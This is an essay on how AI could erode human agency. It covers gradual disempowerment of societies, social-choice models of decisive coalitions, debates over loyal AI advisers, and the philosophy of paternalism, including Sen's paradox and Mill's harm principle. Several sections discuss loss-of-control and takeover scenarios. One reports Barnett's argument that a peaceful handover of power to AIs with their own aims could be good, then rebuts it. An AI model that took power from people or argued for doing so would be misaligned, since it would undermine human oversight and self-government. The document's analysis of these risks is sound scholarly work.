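Even if every AI respected a limit on how much power it could take from people, many AIs together could leave people with little say over their society. Suppose System A explains Mara's two treatments perfectly and she picks the one she wants. Another AI may have decided that her health service should offer only those two treatments, and a third may have set the service's budget. Mara then has more control over her treatment than most patients today, but she and her fellow citizens have less control over the health service.

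Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, says in its *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that AI has increased his own agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations. But he worries that millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could together leave no human really deciding anything.

People could lose shared knowledge in a similar way. In an economic model from MIT, people who learn things for themselves also add to what everyone knows. Accurate answers from AI agents benefit each person who gets them but give people less reason to learn, so shared knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. This result is theoretical, so it shows only that individual gains can occur alongside a collective loss.

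### Why institutions have served people

The best-known argument that people could lose collective control without any AI seizing it is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. It argues that this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI does the work, the dependence ends, and votes and strikes lose much of their force too.

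In the economy, people are both the main workers and the main customers. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Most of a café's customers have money for coffee because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money no longer goes to them unless governments redistribute it. Companies that insist on human oversight would struggle to compete. One reader of the paper imagined a firm that spends $10,000 a month on one person and five AI workers, and a rival that spends the same on ten AI workers. People might also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make AI more likely to take them.

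People could lose control of the economy while getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold while the share spent on things people want fell from 70% to 14%, people would consume twice as much as before, but the other 86% of the economy would serve other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

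States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive. If AI could do the work of police and soldiers, the state would also depend less on people who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

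The comparison with oil is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Someone who accepts the argument can reply that Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and its army, and that pensioners' votes count because working people run the elections and respect the results. Every existing state has needed more than a small fraction of its people, so there is no historical evidence of how a state that didn't would treat them.

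The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have so far needed people to spread them. A harmful ideology can last a long time, but a community that it ruins will have trouble passing it on. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss things with one another could keep such an ideology going without healthy human followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, later AI models learned from that writing, and some models from other companies could easily take on the same character. Sydney did little harm, and it spread partly because people found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that culture could survive without them.

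### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues describe how using one institution to repair another can shift the burden from one system to another. For example, the state could share out the profits from AI, but citizens who live on state payments have less power over the state than citizens whose taxes pay for it. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would limit the state, but would also make it more vulnerable to whatever is shaping voters' opinions.

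Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. None of this requires an AI to disobey its operator, because the operators themselves are under pressure to hand over more control.

The argument is most persuasive as a warning that obedient AI systems would not automatically keep societies under human control. It is weaker as a forecast because it includes no estimate of how strong each of these pressures would be or how hard people would push back.

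### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking losses of collective control with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In this theory, a coalition is decisive if the group adopts whatever the coalition's members all agree on. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux would measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

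Take a council of five that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three members from five. Now suppose the town replaces councillors with AIs one at a time:

| AIs on the council | Majorities of three people | Majorities of three AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten ways people could form a majority without an AI, though it looks harmless because they still hold four of the five seats. After the third, the two remaining people can't pass anything without an AI's vote, even if they agree.

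Moon and Boudreaux call giving AIs decision-making power "AI enfranchisement" and removing people from decisions "human disenfranchisement". The town could remove people without giving an AI any votes, for example by cutting the council from five people to three. In the remaining mechanism, "agenda control", an AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. If an AI picks three of forty building plans for an all-human council to vote on, the table would still show ten human majorities. But the council can't choose any of the other 37 plans, even if all five councillors would have preferred one of them, and they may never learn that it existed. A useful audit would therefore have to count the options people never saw.

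In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. By the standard definitions, a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and nobody thinks the jurors have lost control. A human dictator would be a minimal coalition of one. So the end state is worrying only if most people are outside the coalition, and it is AI control only if the coalition consists of AIs.

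The end state might be reversible, but Boudreaux gives separate reasons for expecting that people couldn't recover from it: AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and AI might be very hard to remove from so many institutions. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that governments consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as the military.

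The model can be used to measure lost control, but it is not evidence that people are losing it. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Override rates are hard to interpret, since people may stop overriding an AI because it has improved or because they have stopped checking. RAND is also developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

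Figures on how much work people delegate to AI would not be enough to show whether they had lost control. Suppose a company found that AI led a quarter of its research, up from almost none six months earlier. Its staff might still be able to stop that work. To know whether they had lost control, we would also need to know how often they rejected the AI's results and whether they could continue the research without it.

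### Whether people with good advisers would let it happen

The main criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people with loyal and capable AI advisers would see the danger coming. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that shareholders, board members and politicians would ask their AIs how a proposed arrangement would affect them, and would choose something else if they learned that they would lose all their power. They would do this to keep their own power, without needing to be public-spirited or to cooperate with one another.

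One of the paper's authors replied that people can see a trap and still walk into it if avoiding it would require a large sacrifice. Another imagined two rival groups. The first tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The second gives its AI the same instruction but adds that the people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, he expected it to be the first, and he expected its people to have lost control by then.

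The critic answered that a loyal AI could compete just as hard as any other and still let its owners decide how to use what it gained. The condition would then barely lower the second group's chance of winning. It would lower that chance more if making an AI loyal takes time. The critic supposed that either group might start up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely, and that the second group pauses for one month to work on loyalty. The second group then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 1/3. If the month's work succeeds half the time, the group has a 1/6 chance of winning with a loyal AI, compared with 1/2 if it could make its AI loyal without delay or risk of failure.

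The critic saw this as a burden people bear once, while he took the author to assume they would have to keep bearing it. If people faced the same contest three times, independently, their chance of coming through would fall from 1 in 6 to 1 in 216. Who is right therefore depends on whether a loyal AI can keep its successors loyal without much burden, which nobody knows yet.

Good advice also helps only if people want it and act on it. Another participant pointed out that if half of the relevant leaders let their AIs negotiate an end to a race and the other half think this is stupid, the race continues. People may also prefer advisers that agree with them, as many of Claude's users seem to.

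The paper also questioned whom the AIs would be loyal to. A government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, and prime ministers and chief executives already spend much of their time serving the institutions they supposedly run. If the AI instead obeyed the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship. Critics whose argument relies on loyal AI advisers therefore need to explain how ordinary citizens would get AIs that serve them, and how their advice would affect what the government did.

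### Whether the owners would stay in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, argues that some people would keep control even if nobody needed human workers. If AIs can't own property, the income from their work goes to the people who own them. If AIs do earn wages, competition between them may push those wages down to what it costs to run the AIs, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also keep some control over culture through what they chose to buy. The critique estimates that total human disempowerment with loyal AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by disloyal AI.

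The paper's authors replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing to fall back on. They also said that people can keep formal ownership of something after losing control of it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends it. Another participant objected that Parliament fought Charles I and executed him, which gave later kings good reason to give up power. On that reading, the example fits a violent AI takeover better than a gradual one.

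On culture, the authors answered that buying power doesn't protect people if AI shapes what they want to buy. The critique had already argued that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. That argument seems too optimistic about harms that take decades to appear, but it is a reason to doubt that culture would inevitably turn against people.

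The critique also makes the best case it can for the view it rejects. Companies might be able to build truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and they might come to believe their own advertising. Nobody would then get a clear warning. The critique describes this scenario as coherent and more convincing than expected, but still much less worrying than an AI that seeks power or a small group that uses AI to seize it.

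The two sides disagree less about collective control than they seem to. If a few dozen owners and officials keep control of AI and everyone else loses their influence, people in general have lost collective control, even though some humans still control AI. The critics' argument should not reassure Mara much unless she is one of the owners. It matters more for choosing remedies, because limits on what AIs may own would not stop a few people from owning all the AIs.

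The critique suggests putting off most work on the problem, because a gradual loss would give people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. That is reasonable if people can still reverse the early steps. But if they lose the necessary skills or political influence along the way, as Boudreaux fears, they may wait until it is too late to respond effectively.

### Steering the technology

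All of these arguments largely assume that AI will replace people wherever it can. The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks this is a choice rather than inevitable. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that companies and governments can develop technology to replace workers or to make them more useful, and that the outcome depends on who has the power to decide. In Britain, most workers gained little from the first decades of industrialisation. They did better later, when new technology created new kinds of work and they had won more political power.

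Acemoglu thinks companies do too much of what he calls "so-so" automation. For example, replacing a call centre's staff with an AI that handles calls slightly worse may save the company money while adding little to what the economy produces. By contrast, an AI that helps an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault lets her do work she couldn't do before.

Taxes are one reason companies favour machines over workers. Acemoglu and his colleagues estimated that in the 2010s the United States taxed labour at 25% or more and equipment and software at about 5%. If a worker and a machine each cost $100 before tax, the worker costs at least $125 after tax and the machine about $105, so a company would buy the machine even if the worker were somewhat better. Acemoglu, Johnson and the economist David Autor have proposed taxing labour and machines more equally, funding research on AI that complements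 human skills, giving workers more say over how employers use AI, and building enough expertise in government to judge which systems help.

These measures would make it cheaper to keep people involved, but they depend on people still having something to add. If an AI alone eventually did every job better than a person with an AI, steering would be useful only towards jobs that people want other people to do. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs usually do worse than the better partner alone, which is a warning, though the systems they studied were not designed to make people more capable. Steering may also work better early on, while workers still have the bargaining power to demand it.

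Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures, including taxing AI revenue to support human participation, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Companies gain more by evading a rule when the work it keeps AI from doing is more valuable, and a country that limits AI alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Keeping collective control would therefore take agreement between countries as well as better domestic taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

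*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone a one-time share of AI profits, as investments, and letting them spend only the income. People would then not depend on the government for a new payment each year, although they would still depend on the government to protect their property.

People would also need a way to decide together what AI should do. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating a deployed AI as a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome, as an election does. Designers could then test it against the standards social choice theorists use for voting rules, such as never rejecting an option that everyone prefers. These tests could show whether a system responds fairly to people's preferences, but not whether AI had already shaped those preferences.

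### Whether losing control peacefully would be bad

Some people doubt that humans should try to keep control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. It compares human rule in a world with such AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

If aligned AIs ran the world by values that people endorse, those values would keep their causal influence but people would lose theirs. Whether this would count as disempowerment depends on the definition. *human empowerment in an ai society* counts it as disempowerment when humans, "or human-endorsed values", lose causal influence. A welfarist could be content with the arrangement, but someone who objects to domination could accept it only if people were able to take control back.

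Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, goes further and argues that a peaceful loss of human control could be good even if AIs have aims of their own. He compares humanity to the aristocrats who lost influence during the Industrial Revolution. Few people now regret that loss, partly because the economy grew, so others could become richer without making aristocrats poorer. The other reason is that everyone else's interests mattered too, and many of those people gained. Barnett thinks both points could apply to AI. People could live off their property and trade with AIs, much as retired people live off investments. AIs might also have interests that count morally, in which case favouring humans merely for being biological would be arbitrary. He compares AIs to children, whom we allow to grow up and pursue their own goals within the law.

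To illustrate the economic part, suppose people own 99% of all wealth and AIs own 1%, and that people's wealth grows by 5% a year and the AIs' by 10%. After about a century, the AIs would own half of everything, but people would be about 125 times richer than at the start. After that, people's share would keep shrinking towards zero even as their wealth grew. If only absolute wealth matters, this would not be bad for people.

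People would need more than wealth to stay safe. Barnett expects the law to protect them, because it already protects each of us even though everyone else combined is far stronger. One reader asked in reply whether chimpanzees could have protected their habitat from humans by establishing laws. The law also protects a weak person partly because others need the same protection and because the police and judges are people like her. AIs might maintain the legal system out of respect for people or because they found its rules useful, but they might not need its protection themselves. The price of land and energy could also rise faster than people's wealth.

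A deeper problem with the comparison is that aristocrats lost the power to rule other people, and in democracies kept an equal vote, while people who lost collective control to AIs would lose the power to rule themselves. An impartial person can oppose aristocratic privileges and still think everyone should have a say in how they live. If AIs have morally important interests, the comparison is a good argument against humans owning and commanding them as they please. It does not show that AIs should govern humans, any more than the decline of the aristocracy showed that commoners should have governed aristocrats without giving them a vote.

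Nobody knows whether any AI has interests in this sense. Barnett himself thinks the important moral boundary is between minds that can feel and minds that can't. If AIs turned out to feel nothing, people would have given up control without benefiting anyone else. Even if some AIs could feel, treating existing beings impartially would not oblige people to create new ones that would outnumber and outbid them. Some utilitarians would reply that creating enough happy AIs could make the world better overall, even if people lost control. That conclusion depends on giving great weight to beings who don't exist yet, which many people who care about impartiality refuse to do.

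A society could also decide to give up some of its power, just as a person can delegate. People might conclude that AIs deserve a vote, or that an AI should run the courts, and agree to it after a long public debate, with a way to reverse the decision. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which nobody makes that decision. Companies and governments each hand a little more power to AI because their competitors do, and people may not realize what they have given up until they try to use it.

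## How to weigh agency against welfare, safety and other people's agency

Most people in this debate value both agency and other things, so they need a way to weigh agency against health, safety and what other people want, whether they are deciding who runs a country or who picks Mara's treatment. One approach treats agency as one good among others, which people may trade for enough of something else. Another sets a minimum level of agency and gives priority to getting everyone up to it. A third holds that people have a right to make certain decisions, and that this right limits what anyone may do to bring about good results.

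### Agency as one good among others

Mill and Wall both count deciding for oneself as one part of a good life. This affects how we judge whether an AI has helped someone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) points out, if a person's good includes making her own decisions, we can't tell from her health and income alone whether overriding her left her better off.

Suppose Mara, deciding alone, picks the treatment she would want on reflection 80% of the time. System B picks it 90% of the time, and Mara picks it 88% of the time if System A advises her. These figures are invented. Let *V* be the value to her of getting the right treatment, and *w* the value of deciding for herself. On average, she can expect:

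- 0.80*V* + *w* if she decides alone,
- 0.90*V* if System B decides,
- 0.88*V* + *w* if she decides with System A's advice.

If the right treatment is worth *V* to her and making the decision herself is worth *w*, she should decide alone rather than leave the choice to System B only if *w* is more than 0.10*V*. If she decides with System A's advice, *w* only has to be more than 0.02*V*. For example, if *V* is 100 points and *w* is 5, she gets 85 points on average by deciding alone, 90 by leaving the choice to System B and 93 by deciding with System A's advice.

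Good advice therefore makes choosing much more worthwhile, but only if the decision is still hers. If System A steered her so strongly that deciding was worth only a third as much to her, she would get about 89.7 points with its advice, slightly fewer than with System B.

The answer also depends on how *w* changes with the stakes. The table ranks the three arrangements from best to worst under different assumptions:

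| Value of deciding (*w*) | Small stakes (*V* = 20) | Medium stakes (*V* = 100) | Large stakes (*V* = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | Advice, alone, System B | Advice, System B, alone | System B, advice, alone |
| 5% of *V* | Advice, System B, alone | Advice, System B, alone | Advice, System B, alone |
| *V*² ÷ 2,000 | System B, advice, alone | Advice, System B, alone | Advice, alone, System B |

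If deciding for herself is always worth the same to Mara, she should choose her own curtains and let System B make the decisions that shape her life. Most defenders of choice would want the opposite, so they have to assume that *w* grows faster than *V*, as in the last row. Bartling and colleagues found that people valued control more when the stakes were higher, which counts against a fixed *w* but doesn't show that *w* grows faster than *V*.

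A choice can also have high stakes without being personal. The wrong anaesthetic could kill Mara, but she probably doesn't want to choose the anaesthetic herself, so *V* is large and *w* is close to zero. Both are large for her choice between more life and more work.

This approach works least well when someone loses her agency a little at a time. Suppose Mara makes 500 decisions a year, and System B would do better on each by one point, even after counting what deciding is worth to her. On this approach, she should hand over all 500. A defender can reply that *w* should rise as she has fewer decisions left, so that at some point System B's lead no longer justifies handing over another. That is sensible, but it means accepting that some agency matters far more than the rest, which is the main idea behind a threshold.

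### Agency as a minimum for everyone

The philosopher Rutger Claassen bases a theory of justice on what he calls "navigational agency". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Capabilities in a Just Society* explains this as people being able to move freely between social practices, leave one altogether, or have a fair chance to change it. Someone who can leave her church, or stay and campaign to reform it, has this kind of agency. It requires certain capabilities, including civil liberties. According to Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism*, it is plausible to prioritize raising everyone's capabilities to a sufficient level.

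A threshold applies to a person's life as a whole, so it doesn't directly determine who should choose Mara's treatment. If she runs her own finances, work and friendships, she may be well above the minimum even if System B chooses her treatment. Some philosophers set a separate threshold for each central area of life. On their view, Mara should decide, because her freedom to travel can't make up for having no say over her health.

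The threshold could even count against letting Mara decide. Suppose the treatment that lengthens her life would also leave her too confused to manage her own affairs. An AI that had to keep everyone's agency above the threshold might refuse to let her choose it. The AI would be restricting her agency now to preserve it later, which is similar to Mill's argument against enforcing slavery contracts. But Mara might reasonably want the extra years anyway.

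A threshold also gives strange results both above and below it. Suppose we could score agency from 0 to 100 and set the minimum at 40. If only the minimum matters, an AI could lower people from 95 to 41 for a slight gain in comfort, and nobody would have grounds to complain. If people below the minimum have absolute priority, raising one person from 39 to 40 would matter more than any benefit to a million people at 41. Some people, such as those with advanced dementia, might never reach 40 however much anyone spent on them.

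The main alternative, used in Heitzig and Potham's formula, is to help people more the less agency they have, without setting a minimum. Another is to protect the minimum first but still count agency above it as one good among others. This would stop an AI from reducing people's agency to 41 for no benefit, though someone would still have to decide where the minimum lies and what may outweigh agency above it.

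### Agency as a right

Mill wrote that the individual is "sovereign" over "his own body and mind." The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a right to autonomy. He thought a competent adult's life belongs to her alone, so the decisions about it must be hers unless they directly violate other people's interests.

A common objection is that almost everything people do affects somebody else. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, tries to avoid this problem by looking at why someone interferes. He proposes that nobody may act solely or overridingly for a competent adult's own good without her authorisation.

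In Groll's example, Fatima loves loud concerts, but her doctors have warned that she may go deaf within a year unless she wears earplugs. Her friend Rob hides her car keys to stop her from driving to a concert. He has obviously violated her rights, since the keys are hers. In a second version, she plans to take Rob's car, with or without his permission, and he hides his own keys. Groll argues that Rob still wrongs her, because he acts for her good without caring whether she wants him to.

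The second version is more like an AI that declines to help. On this account, an assistant that refused to book Fatima's ticket purely to protect her hearing would wrong her, but it would not wrong her in this way if it refused because its maker doesn't allow it to spend money. Users can rarely check which reason applies, so on Groll's view they often couldn't tell whether an AI had wronged them.

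Groll does not want to condemn surprise parties or ordinary kindness, because he thinks people usually authorise these implicitly. He also thinks partners give each other a loosely defined permission to look after one another. Mara's years with System B might similarly authorise it to remind her to eat, but hardly to pick her treatment. If it picked one without asking, it would wrong her even if it picked correctly, and raising its accuracy from 90% to 99% would not change that.

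This view is hardest to accept when a tiny interference would prevent an enormous loss. Feinberg treated sovereignty as all or nothing, however small the interference or great the harm. Taken literally, this would forbid delaying a competent friend by one minute to save her from a lifetime of deafness. Groll replies that a right doesn't have to be absolute, so interference can always be wrong in one respect and still be justified overall.

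But if the right can be overridden whenever the benefits outweigh it, it is just a high value for *w*. To differ from the first approach, it has to forbid some interference that would do more good than harm. For example, it might allow interference only to prevent a disaster, and never for the ten extra points in a hundred that System B offers. A right also creates a duty to explain, even when overriding it is justified. If Rob was justified in hiding the keys, he should still explain himself to Fatima, whereas on the first approach he would have nothing to apologise for if the benefits outweighed the harm.

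### Sen's liberal paradox

An AI that serves many people can override their say over their own affairs even if it always does what all of them prefer. Sen showed that this rule can have that effect in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He had in mind small personal matters, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which he says society should leave to you even if most people are nosy enough to have a view about it.

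In his example, two men called Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it. Prude wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

| | Lewd's ranking | Prude's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Prude reads it | Nobody reads it |
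| Middle | Lewd reads it | Prude reads it |
| Worst | Nobody reads it | Lewd reads it |

Suppose each man has the final say on whether he reads the book himself or nobody does. The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out, has three steps:

1. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
2. Prude would rather have nobody read the book than read it himself, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
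3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so an AI that follows unanimous preferences ranks it higher.

The ranking is circular, so every option has another ranked above it. The AI can't give the book to Lewd, because both men prefer that Prude read it. Giving it to Prude overrides Prude's say over whether he reads it, and throwing it away overrides Lewd's.

The problem arises even when the two men's rights have no option in common. Suppose one person has the final say between *a* and *b*, and another between *c* and *d*. The first ranks the options *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and the second ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Their rights put *a* above *b* and *c* above *d*. Both prefer *b* to *c* and *d* to *a*, so the ranking is circular again. Sen proved that any rule that follows unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say between some pair of options will produce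 a circular ranking for some sets of preferences.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's theorem to training an AI. In its example, two raters compare three possible outputs: that a political party is fascist, that it is not, and that the question is complicated. This example is weaker than Sen's because what an AI tells the public about a party is neither rater's private business, so it is unclear why one of them should have the final say. The paradox is more relevant to an AI that runs a household or a hospital ward, where people have strong views about how the others live.

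### Ways out of the paradox

One response is to stop always following unanimous preferences. Unanimity is sometimes poor evidence of what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. An AI that arranged the duel would be doing what both men wanted, but it would be acting on their mistake. Lewd and Prude haven't made a factual mistake, so an AI would need a different reason to ignore their shared preference.

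That reason could be that their preferences are meddlesome. The paradox doesn't arise if people care only about their own reading, and Sen suggested that freedom may ultimately depend on people learning to respect one another's personal choices. An AI could disregard meddlesome preferences only if it could recognise them. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) describes a girl, Aditi, who walks to a shop for ice cream while her mother worries about where she is. The mother's worry is a preference about her daughter's life, yet few people would call it meddlesome.

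Other critics think the two men could settle the matter themselves with a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Each would be giving up his say voluntarily. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) objects that somebody has to enforce the contract. If an AI did, it would have to monitor what Lewd reads for as long as the contract lasted.

If there is only one copy of the book, Prude and Lewd may not need a contract. Prude can take the book and read it, because he knows that Lewd will read it otherwise. This suggests that Sen described rights wrongly. If a right is control over what one does, and not over how society ranks the results, Prude has used his right and both men have got a result they prefer to Lewd reading the book.

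Treating rights as control over one's own actions doesn't always lead to a result that everyone likes. In an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Alice wants a blue house and Bob wants a green one, but they hate each other so much that each would accept an ugly house if the other had one too. If they choose separately, they get blue and green, although both would prefer the uglier red and yellow. An AI that repainted the houses red and yellow would please them both more, but it would be making a decision that neither had asked it to make.

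Another way to avoid the conflict is to narrow the right. Saari and Petron (2019) would give people the final say only over choices that do not impose "strong negative externalities", meaning serious harm to people who did not make the choice. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) goes further and restricts each person's say to choices that leave everybody else exactly as well off in every possible outcome. The stricter limit resolves the conflict, but Prude's disgust would then be enough to take away Lewd's say over what he reads.

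Some followers of Mill would instead use unanimity to choose a code of rights, and let people do as they like within it. This suits AI well, because an AI could treat each person's say over his own affairs as fixed, propose deals, and act on a deal only if the people involved accepted it. Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd read it, but the AI should not treat that preference as agreement to read it.

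### Mill's harm principle

Mill set limits on a person's freedom to choose with two maxims, which philosophers now call the harm principle. The first is that society may not hold people to account for actions that concern only their own interests, though others may advise them, try to persuade them or avoid them. The second is that society may hold people to account for actions that harm other people's interests, and may punish them if it needs to for its own protection.

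The harm principle gives Lewd's interest in reading more weight than Prude's dislike of his reading. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) identifies conditions, concerning how people's preferences relate to their own interests and to what others want, under which the harm principle and unanimous preference support the same changes. The two can support different changes for people like Lewd and Prude, because their preferences have little to do with their own welfare.

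Under Mill's principle, harm to others is necessary to justify interference, but not sufficient. Someone who wins a job disappoints the other applicants, and Mill thought they had no right to be protected from this unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. So an AI that helps Mara write a better application doesn't wrong her rivals, but it would wrong them if it sent in fifty fake applications so that nobody read theirs.

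### Soft and hard paternalism

When a choice affects only the person who makes it, interference is paternalistic, but not all paternalism is equally objectionable. Soft paternalism interferes with people who may not be acting voluntarily or may not know what they are doing. Hard paternalism overrides people who are competent and informed.

Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought others should only warn him, since only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think.

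A soft paternalist would hold the man back only until he understood the danger, then let him cross even if he meant to die. A hard paternalist might still stop him. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson (2005) explains that Feinberg accepted criminal laws against self-harm only where people's conduct is not substantially voluntary.

Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, calls paternalism internal if it corrects people by a standard within their own outlook, such as what their ideal selves would think, and external if the standard comes from somewhere else. System B's paternalism is internal because the system claims to choose what Mara would want on reflection. It is still hard rather than soft if Mara is competent and knows the facts, because judging her decision by her own standard doesn't make it any less voluntary.

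An AI could also stretch soft paternalism to cover nearly everything. It will usually be able to find that someone is tired, in a hurry or biased in some way. If any such flaw made a decision involuntary, no one would be competent to refuse the AI's help. The bridge case supports only the narrower claim that doubts about a person's state of mind can justify stopping her long enough to check, but not deciding for her once she has understood the warning.

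### Driving, self-harm and dangerous knowledge

Of these cases, the harm principle applies most easily to driving, because bad drivers injure other people. The principle gives no reason to stop someone from racing alone on a private track, and making her wear a helmet there would be paternalistic. Some people would defend a helmet law by saying that she really prefers safety to convenience, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this defence fails if she actually prefers to feel the wind in her hair.

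Self-harm is harder, because people in a crisis may want something very different a week later. One argument for intervening is that people know they are vulnerable to depression, so they would all agree in advance to a short intervention to check for it and try to treat it. If a suicidal user asks an AI for help in dying, the AI could refuse, stay in the conversation and direct the user to people who can help. This is soft paternalism, even though the AI withholds only its own help, because the crisis gives it good reason to doubt that the request is a settled choice. That argument does not apply to a mountaineer who has planned a dangerous climb for years, or to Mara if she calmly refuses both treatments.

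Mill's discussion of poisons is still useful for thinking about dangerous knowledge. He would have banned poisons if people used them only for murder, but they also had innocent uses. He accepted warning labels, since no buyer could wish not to know that a substance was poisonous. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate purposes. He suggested that sellers record the buyer's name and address, the date, the quantity and the stated purpose, and perhaps require a witness.

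An AI developer could do much the same. Its model could answer ordinary questions about household chemicals with a warning, but give detailed help with dangerous pathogens only to researchers whose identity it had checked, and record what they asked. But a register works mostly by making poisoners easier to catch. That is little use if one misuse could kill thousands, and a buyer can copy knowledge, unlike arsenic, as often as he likes. For the worst cases, the developer therefore has to prevent misuse, which may mean refusing some honest researchers too.

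Mill also warned that governments easily abuse the power to prevent crime, because they can portray almost any freedom as making some crime easier. An AI that withheld anything a criminal might find useful would refuse to explain locks, maps and medicines.

Mill thought that if people may do something, others should generally be free to advise them to do it, but he was unsure about advisers who profit when people follow their advice, such as the owner of a gambling house. A company that earns more the longer people talk to its AI is in a similar position when the AI advises them to keep talking.

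### What changes the answer

System B's accuracy matters less when people can reverse mistakes. Suppose Mara could switch treatments after a month and recover half the value she had lost. She would then get 0.90*V* + *w* by deciding alone and 0.95*V* if System B decided, so deciding alone would be better if *w* were more than 0.05*V*. An AI has a weaker claim to decide for people when they can easily correct their own mistakes, but letting it decide is also less dangerous when they can easily correct its mistakes.

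Who a mistake would harm also matters. If a wrong choice by Mara would also do four times as much damage to other people as to her, the threshold for deciding alone rises from 0.10*V* to 0.50*V*. On a rights-based view, the change is more fundamental, because her right covers only decisions about her own life. Mara also can't authorise System B on other people's behalf if its mistakes would harm them.

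The more central a choice is to someone's life, the higher *w* is. Centrality also affects whether losing the choice would take her below a minimum level of agency. An outsider can't always tell how central a choice is. Most people would hand over the choice of what to eat without much regret, but for someone with strict religious rules about food, it may be one of the most important choices she makes.

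The size of the AI's advantage matters most if agency is one good among others. If System B were right 99% of the time and Mara did no better than before, *w* would have to exceed 0.19*V* to justify letting her decide alone, and 0.11*V* to justify letting her decide with advice. This advantage matters less to someone who defends a minimum, and hardly at all to someone who thinks Mara has a right to decide, unless it would prevent a disaster. Better AI could also give better advice. If System A could raise Mara's accuracy to 98%, *w* would only have to exceed 0.01*V* to justify letting her decide with advice.

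These considerations can conflict. An airline pilot may care about flying more than anything else in her life. If an AI flew much more safely than she did, her passengers would still have a strong case for letting it fly, because her mistakes could kill them too. She could still fly a glider over empty country, where she would be risking only her own life.
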